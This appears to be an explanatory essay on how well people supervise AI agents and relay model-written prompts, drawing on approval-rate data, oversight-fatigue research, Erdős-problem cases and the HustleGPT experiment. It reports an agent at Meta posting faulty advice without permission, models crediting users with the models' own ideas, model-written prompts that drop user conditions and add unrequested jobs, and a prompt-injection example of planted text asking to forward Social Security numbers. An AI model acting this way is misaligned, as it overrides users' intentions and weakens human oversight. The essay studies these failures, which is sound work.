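Refusing advice doesn't prove that someone is checking it well. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was wrong on a quarter of the trials, and people overrode it on 30.5 percent of all trials. They overrode about 39 percent of the wrong advice and about 28 percent of the correct advice. Richer interfaces made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was wrong. Between two of the conditions, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent,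 while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8 to 35.4 percent.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In real work, users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For each request, the user sees what the model wrote and decides whether to let it run, which is close to what the shop owner does before she pastes.

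A 97 percent approval rate can come from careful or careless reviewing. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 percent. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 percent, but lets about 29 of the dangerous ones through. If only three requests were dangerous, a user with the same approval rate would be refusing at least 27 harmless ones. Carelessness would show in the share of dangerous requests that people approve. It also helps to know how many harmless requests they refuse, since someone who refuses everything never approves a dangerous request.

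Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous permission request in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

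Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so it had a reason to welcome a low human score. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Part of the fall over a session may also be a selection effect, since people who click quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner. Still, the testers were professionals looking at a command meant to be obviously dangerous, and 13.6 percent would need a large correction to count as good supervision.

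The shop owner's repair can still continue only through steps she is willing to take, but the result weakens the argument based on this limit. If people will approve an obviously dangerous command six times out of seven, requiring their approval doesn't rule out much.

Users reject plans more often than permission requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. The shop owner's message 15 is more like a plan, while her eighth command is more like a permission request. This suggests that people exercise more choice over what the model will do than over how it does it. But some of those rejections may be requests for a revision, and a long plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command.

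In the same data, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but interruptions rise partly because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead.

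An interruption doesn't always mean that someone is checking the agent's work, either. A Claude model classified 32 percent of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much. As with approvals, it would be more useful to know how many of the agent's mistakes people caught, which counts of interruptions don't show.

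The Claude Code study of expertise hints that checking helps. Novices' sessions achieved success confirmed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users whom the model rated intermediate or better. When sessions ran into trouble, the rates were 4 percent for novices and 15 percent for experts. But Anthropic had the model rate expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Because the ratings partly reflect checking, the study can't separate its benefit from that of knowing the subject.

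### Losing the ability to check

The studies so far treat a person's skill as fixed, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an AI erodes it. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it matters most.

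By their account, a person using an agent is trying to get something done while also being expected to judge whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than she can read them, and asks for approval so often that she stops paying attention, which they call approval fatigue. She then relies on shortcuts, as in research they cite where experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This makes the 39 percent of rejected plans a little less reassuring, because an agent can still depart from a good plan after the user approves it.

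They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if people approve bad steps without reading them, training may make the model more likely to repeat those steps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from short-term chatbot studies. The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue, but fatigue within a session is different from losing a skill over years. The 11 programmers who relied heavily on AI and still understood their work are a small counterexample. A person who relays by hand at least sees every command and its output and might learn from them, but she might also copy and paste without learning anything.

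Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at the moments that matter and help users regain a sense of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue. When a user is relaying commands, adding friction would mean that the chatbot stops before the eighth of the twelve commands and asks the shop owner whether she needs anything in the log. Asking before every command would probably give her twelve more things to click through.

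### Who seems to have had the idea

People may also check less if they think an idea was theirs. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, uses the term "attribution laundering" for when a model does the thinking and then credits the user with it. For example, the user types something vague, and the model tells her she has raised a great point, then gives a conclusion she hadn't come close to reaching. Tuor thinks this is worse than ordinary flattery because a user who believes she worked something out herself doesn't keep the distance she would if she knew a chatbot was telling her what to do.

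Tuor blames the practice of training models on human preferences. A model could answer a muddled question by telling the user that she is confusing two issues, or that she is touching on an important tension. Tuor guesses that raters would choose the second reply "almost every time", so training would favour it. The essay contains no measurements of how often models give such replies or whether users believe them.

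The essay's one worked example is itself. Tuor wrote it with Claude and coloured the text green for the human's ideas, blue for Claude's and black for shared or unclear ones. The appendix lists Tuor's prompts, including one that corrects the colours. Claude had credited Tuor with spotting a research gap that Claude itself had spotted, which is the error the essay describes. Claude had also failed to credit Tuor with the idea of colouring the text, which is the opposite error. Two mistakes in one document don't establish a tendency either way, and Tuor admits to being unsure where to draw the line between the human's ideas and Claude's.

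If models tend to over-credit users, some of the usage data would need correcting. For example, the estimate that people make about 70 percent of the planning decisions in Claude Code came from a model reading transcripts. Transcripts full of phrases like "as you suggested" might push that figure up. Asking the users wouldn't be a reliable check, because they would have read the same phrases.

### From single answers to many rounds

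Most of the experiments involve one answer at a time, or a new question for each conversation. *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI* (Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas, 2025) is one of the few studies to follow people through repeated exchanges on the same task. Students in a university network science course had a chatbot create datasets with a particular structure, such as a network with one point more central than all the others, and handed in their conversations. The researchers counted 249 prompts that gave general instructions, 239 that specified details of the network, and only 57 that openly disagreed with the output. Many students continued long conversations in which the output didn't match what they had asked for.

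The 57 probably understates how much the students checked, because a student who notices a missing connection can just ask for it, and at least one such request counted as a specification. More importantly, these students wrote their own instructions, whereas a person who relays is closer to following the model's. Padmakumar and colleagues recorded whole working sessions and counted commands that people ran as given, but they didn't separate the cases in which someone returned the result to the model and ran whatever it gave next.

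Relaying a command by hand leaves more time to read it than clicking "approve" does, because copying it, switching windows and pasting it takes several seconds, and no setting removes that delay. The disadvantage is that users may be unable to interpret the feedback. The students who learned to distrust a bad chatbot saw the correct answer on the screen. The shop owner can't interpret her server's responses, so she gives them to the model. If the model has misunderstood the fault, it also judges the evidence that it was wrong. She can judge for herself only whether the site is back, and by the time she sees that, the log is already empty.

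The evidence favours the output-channel view at the eighth command, where someone in her position has little knowledge and no readable feedback. It favours the first view more at message 15, if she treats a list of jobs as Claude Code's users treat a plan. It also favours the first view for an experienced programmer with time to spare. This involves some extrapolation, because the people in these studies were approving, answering or instructing, and hardly any were relaying.

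A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give novices and administrators a broken practice server and a chatbot, and plant one harmful command, early for some people and late for others. They could record how long people looked at each command and whether they changed it or asked about it before running it. Half the participants could get a plain-English note after each step describing what had changed on the server. If they caught many more of the harmful commands than the other half, the main problem would be what relayers can see, and better software could fix much of it.

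## Whether the user's intention survives a prompt the model wrote

When a model writes a whole prompt for a user to pass on, a careful user has to check it for harmful commands and make sure it still asks for what she wanted. She may read every line and still miss that one of her conditions has disappeared, though even a prompt she pastes unread may get her exactly what she had in mind.

### What the new session receives

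The person states a wish in one session, the model there writes a prompt, and she pastes the prompt into a new session, which receives nothing else. Suppose that the shop owner had asked for a prompt instead of accepting the model's summary. She might have typed this:

> Write me a prompt for a new chat. I want the log to stop filling the disk. My big sale starts on Friday, so please don't do anything that could take the shop offline before Monday. And keep any payment errors, because I'm in a dispute with my card company.

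The model might have written this:

> You are a senior Linux administrator. Set up automatic log rotation on my server so logs can never fill the disk again. Compress logs daily, delete anything older than seven days, and restart the affected services to apply the changes. Then review the server for other disk-space risks and fix them.

| What she wanted | What the prompt did with it | What the new session has to go on |
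|---|---|---|
| An end to the disk filling up | Kept it, in better technical language | Her aim |
| Nothing that could take the shop offline before Monday | Left it out and added a restart | An instruction to do what she had ruled out |
| To keep the payment errors | Left it out and added a seven-day limit | An instruction to delete them after a week |
| Nothing further | Added a review of other risks | An open-ended job she never requested |

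It's a competent prompt, and an administrator might write something similar for a server with no sale coming up. It covers log rotation, which she may never have heard of, so in that respect it is better than what she would have typed. She might have forgotten the card dispute too if she had written her own prompt in a hurry, so it is fair to compare the model's prompt with the one she would really have written.

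Additions are easier to catch than omissions. If she reads the prompt, she may notice the word "restart" and worry about it, but she will see no mention of the card company. The model in the new session can't remind her either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has full information about the user's situation.

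### How a model ranks what it reads

Instructions to a model can conflict, so developers rank them by source. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, has six levels. Nobody can override the root rules at the top. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then the instructions of developers who build on the model, then the user's messages. Guidelines, such as defaults about tone, come next, and even hints from context can override them. Text at the bottom level has no authority, and it includes the model's own replies, tool output, and anything that a message quotes.

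This ranking depends on where text arrives, regardless of who wrote it. The application labels each message with a role, and OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users or a catch-all for other data. So "restart the affected services" has no authority in the chat where the model wrote it, but once the shop owner pastes it into a new session without quotation marks, it ranks with anything she typed herself.

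The same thing happens to goals. OpenAI's rule is that a model should never pursue goals by itself in ways that its instructions don't state or logically require. In the first chat, the model can suggest a review of other risks without breaking this rule, since a suggestion isn't an action. In the second chat, the review is a stated instruction, so the model can carry it out without breaking the rule, even though no person proposed it.

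People who think that the user starts every call can defend the use of model-written prompts. Someone who signs a letter her lawyer drafted makes it her own, and pasting a prompt without quotation marks is a bit like signing it. The comparison is weaker if she pasted the prompt within four seconds of receiving it, because she probably didn't read it.

OpenAI has partly anticipated the problem. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, for instance because the user may have pasted text without reading it carefully, the model should lean towards asking her before it does anything with serious consequences. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article of productivity tips and asks for a summary, but the article ends with a request to search her email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary and ask about the rest. That request is clearly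 out of place, whereas an instruction to restart a server looks normal in a prompt about server maintenance. The better a model-written prompt fits its subject, the less likely the model is to ask.

The model should also be careful when an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants. But in the new session, the prompt is nearly all the evidence the model has of what she wants.

When a model hands work directly to another model, OpenAI requires the first to make sure the second stays within the limits the user agreed to. A person who copies the prompt into a new session herself may not realise that she is now responsible for this. A limit such as "nothing before Monday" reaches the new session only if someone writes it into the prompt.

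OpenAI described the same chain of command in March 2026 and added that its production models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise a further revision from August and list no changes to the ranking.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. It names three "principals" whose interests and instructions Claude has to weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its API, and end users. These correspond roughly to OpenAI's upper levels. But in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it hopes Claude will usually understand its situation well enough to work out any rules the company might have written, and to act well where those rules would have failed.

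A model with good judgement could treat a pasted prompt as only partly the user's own words, but it would need some clue to the prompt's origin. The example prompt is written in the user's voice ("my server"), so a model using judgement has no more evidence of its origin than a model following a rule.

The shop owner can show that the model's prompt came from somewhere else by typing her own wishes and quoting the prompt underneath as background. Under OpenAI's ranking, only what she typed then has authority. If she adds "do what it says", she gives the quoted text authority again, though the quotation marks still show that she didn't write it.

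### Rewriting people's image prompts

To measure whether a user's intention survives a rewrite, researchers have to know what it was. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) assigned one in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they showed each of 1,893 people a target image and asked them to reproduce it with an image generator. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. Those whose best image was among the 20 percent closest to the target earned $8 on top of their $4 fee.

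The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator. Some used DALL-E 2, the older model. Others used DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction not to change their prompts. The rest used DALL-E 3 as it normally worked, with the language model GPT-4 rewriting each prompt before the image model received it. None of the participants knew that their prompts might be rewritten.

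A program scored how closely each image resembled its target. People whose DALL-E 3 prompts went through more or less unchanged scored 0.0164 higher on average than people with DALL-E 2, but those whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 higher. The rewriting therefore wiped out 58 percent of the gain from the better model:

(0.0164 − 0.0069) / 0.0164 ≈ 0.58

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 40 to 76 percent. When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added extraneous details or subtly changed the meaning. The shop owner had the same problem, but here the researchers could measure the damage.

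The whole gain was small, at about 0.19 standard deviations. But some rewriting still happened in the group that was supposed to have none, so the comparison may understate the harm. Both image models are now old, and a current language model might rewrite more faithfully.

Jahani and colleagues also measured how scores improved without the rewriting. Rerunning prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 raised scores by 0.0084, which was the effect of the better model alone. The other 0.0079 of the improvement came from the prompts, since people using DALL-E 3 had learned what it could handle and had written prompts that were 24 percent longer. They learned this by trying a prompt, looking at the images and changing the words. A hidden rewrite interferes with that process because the user can no longer tell from the image what her own words did.

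A user who relays a model-written prompt has the advantage of seeing it before she sends it. But if the model writes all her prompts, she still gets little practice in finding out what her own words would have achieved.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects now contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent loads at the start of each session. Several agents have a built-in command that writes this file for the developer, so a model-written prompt can enter each session without anyone pasting it in.

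Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on two sets of real programming tasks: 300 from well-known projects, and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had supplied their own file. With a model-written file, the average success rate fell by 0.5 percent on the first set and 2 percent on the second, but neither drop was statistically significant (p = 0.87 and 0.37). The cost of running the agents rose by 20 and 23 percent, and both increases were statistically significant.

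The agents followed the instructions in the files, which added work and cost without helping them solve more of the tasks. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and opened more files. With a model-written file, GPT-5.2 used 22 percent more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to reason about the first set of tasks.

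The evidence on cost is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study from the same year that found context files made OpenAI's Codex agents more efficient, but criticises that study for not controlling how the agents received the files.

Agents did significantly better with files that developers had supplied than with model-written ones (p = 0.038), though not significantly better than with no file at all (p = 0.21). A developer can include things that aren't obvious from the code, such as a convention the team agreed on, while a model that writes the file from the code can mostly only repeat what the next session could find there. Giving weaker agents files written by stronger ones didn't reliably help either, as results improved by 2 percent on the first set of tasks and worsened by 3 percent on the second.

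These experiments test what a model adds much more than what it leaves out. Each agent received the task separately from the file the model wrote, so it still had the whole task even if the file omitted part of it. The shop owner's new session receives only the prompt the model wrote.

### Instructions for a fresh session

An experiment in an appendix to *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to relaying. The paper presents a benchmark of "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can open when it needs them. In the experiment, one session read a task and wrote skills for it without solving it. A fresh session then got the original task and those skills, but none of the first session's reasoning. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, over 87 tasks, with these skills, with skills that people had curated, and with no skills.

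| Agent and model | No skills | Model-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The curated skills helped a lot, so the agents could use good instructions. But a model did 8 to 12 points worse with skills it had written for its own next session than with no skills at all.

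In one failure, a model's guess became an instruction. The task was to work out an object's mass from a 3D scan. In the first session, the model wrote a skill that gave the scan's coordinates as millimetres, labelled this a "critical gotcha" and included a script to convert them. Both attempts in fresh sessions ran the script without questioning it and got a mass about a thousand times off, though every other step was right. The curated skill included a warning against exactly that assumption. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres. The guess may therefore have been reasonable, but the model in the new sessions had no way to tell that it was a guess.

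The overall fall is harder to interpret. The researchers examined a small number of runs, chosen because their results differed so much between conditions. In 10 of the 12 they checked on Codex and Gemini CLI, the new session never opened or mentioned the skills, so the skills' content can't explain the lower scores in those runs. Missing runs explain only a little of the fall, since counting them all as failures would lower Codex's score by at most about one point and Gemini's by three. On Claude Code, both sessions shared one workspace, and in at least one case writing the skill used up the attempt before the task was finished.

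The penalty was also much smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports an average of 1.3 points. "No benefit" therefore seems a safer reading than "serious harm".

The new session can't overlook a pasted prompt as it can a folder, so the prompt's instructions are more likely to affect the work, for better or worse. The fresh sessions in this experiment also always had the original, human-written task. The millimetre case suggests that having the task is useful but not enough, since both attempts had it and still followed the wrong script.

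### Fifty rounds of relaying

People who work on something for weeks may hand it from session to session many times, and small changes can accumulate, as they do in the children's game of telephone, where each player whispers a message to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes chains in which each copy of a model received a text, followed an instruction and passed its output to the next copy. Each chain started with a human-written text and ran for 50 rounds. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

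They didn't track what the texts were about. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each one was, and checked whether chains with different starting points ended up in similar places. To do this, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

I and s are estimated from the chains. The starting text still matters a great deal after 50 rounds if s is close to 1, and hardly matters if s is close to 0. Applying the equation again predicts what another 50 rounds would do. When s is between −1 and 1, repeating this leads towards a fixed point, I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor with strength 1 − s.

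For example, positivity runs from −1 to 1. Suppose its I is 0.4 and its s is 0.2. A gloomy text that starts at −0.9 reaches 0.22 after 50 rounds and about 0.44 after 100. A cheerful one that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.58 and then to about 0.52. Both approach 0.5, and after 100 rounds it would be hard to tell which text started out gloomy.

Every combination of model, instruction and measure had an attractor. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing, while length rose with some models and fell with others. Attractors were weakest when the model rephrased the text without changing its meaning, stronger when it took inspiration from the text, and strongest when it continued the text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found a similar build-up of small changes in wording, meaning and fact, mostly in chains of translations.

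This suggests that "summarise where we are" is a safer request than "write a prompt for whatever comes next", because the second gives the model more room to depart from what the user intended. But both studies used older models, and tone and length are only indirect evidence of whether a model-written prompt keeps the user's conditions.

More importantly, no person took part in these chains. Each model had only the previous text, whereas a person relaying text may remember what she originally wanted. Perez and colleagues suggest studying networks in which humans and models interact, and the results there could be different.

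Suppose that each new prompt has a 90 percent chance of keeping a condition such as "nothing before Monday". If nobody checks, the condition has a 59 percent chance of surviving five handovers and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Now suppose that the shop owner looks over each prompt before sending it, and that whenever the condition is missing she has an even chance of noticing and putting it back. The chance that the condition is present after a handover then depends on the chance before it:

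chance after = 0.5 + 0.45 × chance before

This has the same form as the equation for the chains, and it settles at 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91 percent, no matter how many handovers there are. So even a rather inattentive person could prevent most of the loss, provided she still remembers the condition and wants it.

That proviso matters more in long projects. If Tuor is right that models often attribute their own suggestions to users, then after ten handovers the shop owner may mistakenly remember asking for the review of disk-space risks. She would then put it back whenever a prompt left it out.

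### Rewriting prompts to raise a score

Developers have models rewrite prompts automatically, and this can work well when they score each version against examples. Suppose the shop owner wants a prompt for answering customers' emails. She collects 60 old emails and sets 20 of them aside. A model answers the other 40 using her first prompt, and she marks 24 of the answers as good. A second model reads the 16 failures and writes three new versions of the prompt, which get 22, 27 and 31 good answers. She keeps the best version and repeats the process until the score stops rising. She then tests the final prompt on the 20 emails she set aside, in case it works only on the ones it was tuned on.

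The rewriting model may add and drop things as freely here as in the server example, but here a bad change lowers the score. If one version promises free returns, which she doesn't offer, she marks those answers wrong and that version loses. Her intention survives because her marks express it, so it doesn't much matter who chose the words.

GPT-4 had no such scoring loop when it rewrote the image prompts. The experiment had a very good measure of what each person wanted, which was how close the image was to the target, but the rewriting step didn't use it. The participants could do something like the loop by hand, comparing each image with the target and trying again. Jahani and colleagues accept that automated prompting can simplify use or improve consistency in some settings. They cite work on clinical notes in which automatic optimisation made results more consistent, though people still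 had to revise the prompts by hand.

The AGENTS.md study contains a good example of checked model-written prompts, although its conclusions are about something else. Many of the smaller projects' problem descriptions were too vague to test an agent on, and some were empty. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write a standard description of each task from the developers' notes and the code change that had solved it. They inspected all 138 descriptions and judged that each had enough detail to solve the task without giving away the answer. Model-written prompts that people paste into a new chat are usually neither based on a known solution nor checked.

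Choosing a model-written prompt by its score preserves the user's intention only where the score measures it. In SkillsBench, the clearest success for model-written skills came from a session that wrote them inside the grading environment. The file named the exact components at fault and listed every item that the test would check. Runs that used it passed every time, while runs that used the curated skill for the same task never did. Li and colleagues nevertheless call the file an answer key, since it would be little use on any other website.

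## Who set the goal in recorded cases

The shop owner set the goal at message 1, but by message 15 she was passing on the model's goal. Recorded cases of relaying cover the same range. In some, people chose the goal and how to measure success before a model wrote anything. In the least clear cases, people spent months posting on behalf of an AI character, and observers still disagree about whose idea it was.

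### Scientists as hands

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study in which humans clearly set the goal. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, picked a routine procedure for copying DNA and had GPT-5 try to make it more efficient. In each of five rounds, the model proposed a batch of changes. Scientists tried them and uploaded the measurements, and the best results went into the next prompt.

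The final procedure was 79 times as efficient as the standard version. Most of that gain came not from the back-and-forth but from a separate stage, in which the model proposed 13 changes at once and got no results in between.

OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do without human ideas, so it fixed the wording of the prompts and allowed no human input beyond clarifying questions. The scientists could postpone a proposal if the lab lacked the materials, but they weren't supposed to improve one. Their role was close to that of Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones. OpenAI also tested a robot that took instructions in plain English as a replacement for the scientists. It ran one of the model's procedures and achieved 89 percent of the improvement that people got from it, though its absolute yields were about ten times lower.

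The goal is still clear. The companies chose the procedure and the measure, and their prompt ruled out some ingredients. They also retested the eight best changes more thoroughly. Many did worse than they had the first time, as expected when the best results are picked from single measurements.

But the person who relays may not be the one who has the goal. A scientist who privately thought the old procedure was good enough would have run the same reactions and uploaded the same numbers.

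### Carrying proofs from one system to another

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website where anyone can comment. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom was surprised that most of the early AI solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots. Some of them often copied text written by a chatbot back into AI systems.

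Erdős Problem 728 is the best-documented case. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n.

Taken literally, Erdős's question has a trivial answer. If b equals n, the gap is a, both products are a! × n!, and the gap can be as large as anyone likes. One way to exclude such answers is to keep a and b below n by a fixed proportion, as the final theorem does. Somebody therefore had to decide what Erdős had meant. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced a proof on 4 January 2026. It settled only one reading of the question, and people on the website agreed to count it as a partial result. Several more people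 then worked on the text.

| January 2026 | Who passed it on | What went in | Where it went | What the person wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the 4th | Barreto | An informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro | Aristotle, a system that writes computer-checkable proofs | A proof of one reading |
| 5th | Barreto | A question about whether the argument could be upgraded | GPT-5.2 Pro | A proof of the reading that the website's users had settled on |
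| 5th–6th | Barreto | GPT-5.2 Pro's new answer | Aristotle | The same proof in checkable form |
| 6th | Boris Alexeev | Aristotle's proof | Aristotle again | A simpler proof |
| Later | Nat Sothanaphan | The simplified proof | ChatGPT | A version that people could read |

The models supplied nearly everything in the third column, but everything in the last column came from humans. ChatGPT also wrote much of the final text, which Sothanaphan checked by hand and partly rewrote.

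The mathematicians were more interested in who had supplied the ideas. For a while, some people thought that Barreto had fed in a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result wasn't "autonomous". Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and The Decoder quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that ChatGPT solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. So a person could choose the problem, clarify it and relay the messages, and the system was still credited with solving it autonomously. "Autonomous" here covers only the planning, which is roughly what someone who divides initiation into parts would say.

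A person who passes one model's output to another can also pass on a mistake, and receive its correction, without noticing either. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) recounts how the mathematicians gave Aristotle a proof drafted by ChatGPT and got back a complete formal proof. Only afterwards did they discover a gap in ChatGPT's draft, which worried them but also confused them, since the formal proof was already complete. They had to translate it back into ordinary mathematics to learn that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. Their goal didn't change because the statement to be proved stayed the same, and a proof of something else wouldn't have counted.

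Liam Price, a friend of Barreto's who did not finish college, had a much looser goal. One Monday afternoon in spring 2026, Price entered Problem 1196 into GPT-5.4 Pro, and a single prompt produced a proof by a route that nobody had tried on this type of question. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* quotes him as saying that he didn't know what the problem was and was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes". Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had once got stuck on the same conjecture, called the raw output "quite poor". Experts had to work out what it meant, and Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof.

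Price would presumably have been happy to solve almost any problem on the list, so his goal was loosely defined, but it was clearly his own. He also deliberately relays output between sessions by hand. According to Quanta, he asks one session for a solution, asks a fresh session to check it, and repeats this until the result looks workable. He says he can't verify the mathematics, so he relies on Barreto's help to find people who can.

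A prompt can leave out part of a person's goal even when the goal is clear. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted what the pair thought was their first success, a proof of Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977. The pair had wanted to be the first to solve it, but a model can produce a correct proof for a problem that has already been solved.

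Companies have built software that does the carrying Price did. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each, but people had chosen the list of problems.

### The human liaison

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall gave it $100 and a single goal, to make as much money as possible in the shortest possible time, legally. Mollman (2023) reprints his prompt in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*. Fall called GPT-4 "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" and himself its liaison with the physical world. He wrote, "I will do everything you say", but ruled out manual labour.

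Fall kept his promise when the model told him to choose a subject for a website. He replied that it was in charge, and it chose eco-friendly gadgets and named the business Green Gadget Guru. He had it write a prompt for the logo, pasted the prompt unchanged into OpenAI's image generator, and used the first picture, although he designs brands for a living and found the prompt far too long. When a web developer asked for a share of the profits, Fall passed the request to the model and relayed its offer of 1.5 percent of revenue, which the developer accepted.

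Fall told The Startup Ideas Podcast, "I will never make a decision." He also said he felt safe running the experiment because the model could take real action only through him. These remarks don't fit together well, since a person who never makes a decision isn't much of a safeguard. But Fall did make decisions. He rejected the model's first plan, which was to buy a lawnmower and print flyers, because he wanted to stay at his computer. The next day he changed the target to $100,000.

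He also had a goal beyond the one he gave the model. Mercury's *How to use AI to bootstrap* (2023) reports that he first asked ChatGPT to play a ruthless robot with no moral compass, which it declined to do. He then thought of giving it $100 and following its instructions exactly. He wanted to put "the robot in charge and act as its servant", and on the podcast he called the project an experiment and an art project. He considered asking the model to run the project his biggest contribution.

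Fall's project did very well as art, and Fall went from fewer than 4,000 Twitter followers to more than 96,000 within days. But the business made $130 in its first month, mostly from promoted tweets. Harrison Dupré later reported in *Remember That Guy Who Gave ChatGPT $100 to Start a Business?* that the website, whose blog posts had been placeholder Latin, was gone. Fall had tweeted that supporters had put in about $7,700. Harrison Dupré couldn't establish whether the money ever reached the business, though Fall came across as overwhelmed rather than malicious.

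The ending is good evidence that the person starts every call. Fall had told Harrison Dupré that this was an "AI directed website moving at human speed", and by the time of the article he hadn't posted on Twitter or Instagram since May. The model would presumably still have worked on making money, but only if someone wrote to it.

Some of Fall's imitators set more of the goal themselves. About 250 people soon joined an online group for similar experiments, and one man who already seemed to care about non-alcoholic beer told the model to work on that. A later project gave the model more control than Fall had. *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?* (nathanbsmith729, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which ChatGPT received closing prices every trading day and had "full control" over a portfolio of shares in very small companies. According to the project's page, *LLM Trading Lab*, it began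 with an advert for AI stock picks and the question of whether they would work. As with Fall, the model was meant to make money, and the person wanted to see whether it could.

The website RentAHuman has turned Fall's role into paid work. AI agents search its listings, post tasks and pay people to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups, and adds that an agent usually works for a company or developer who connected it. In an example from Semafor, an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies were low. The delivery was the agent's idea, but it served human goals, since the organisers presumably wanted a good convention and the courier wanted the fee.

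### Advice that nobody told the agent to post

In March 2026, news reports described an accident at Meta in which the people involved had ordinary goals and an AI agent added a step. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, an engineer asked colleagues a technical question on an internal forum. One colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. The engineer followed the advice, which was wrong, and for over two hours a large amount of company data was open to engineers who weren't authorised to see it.

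Meta confirmed that an incident happened and rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the duration as nearly two hours and presents the whole account as an allegation.

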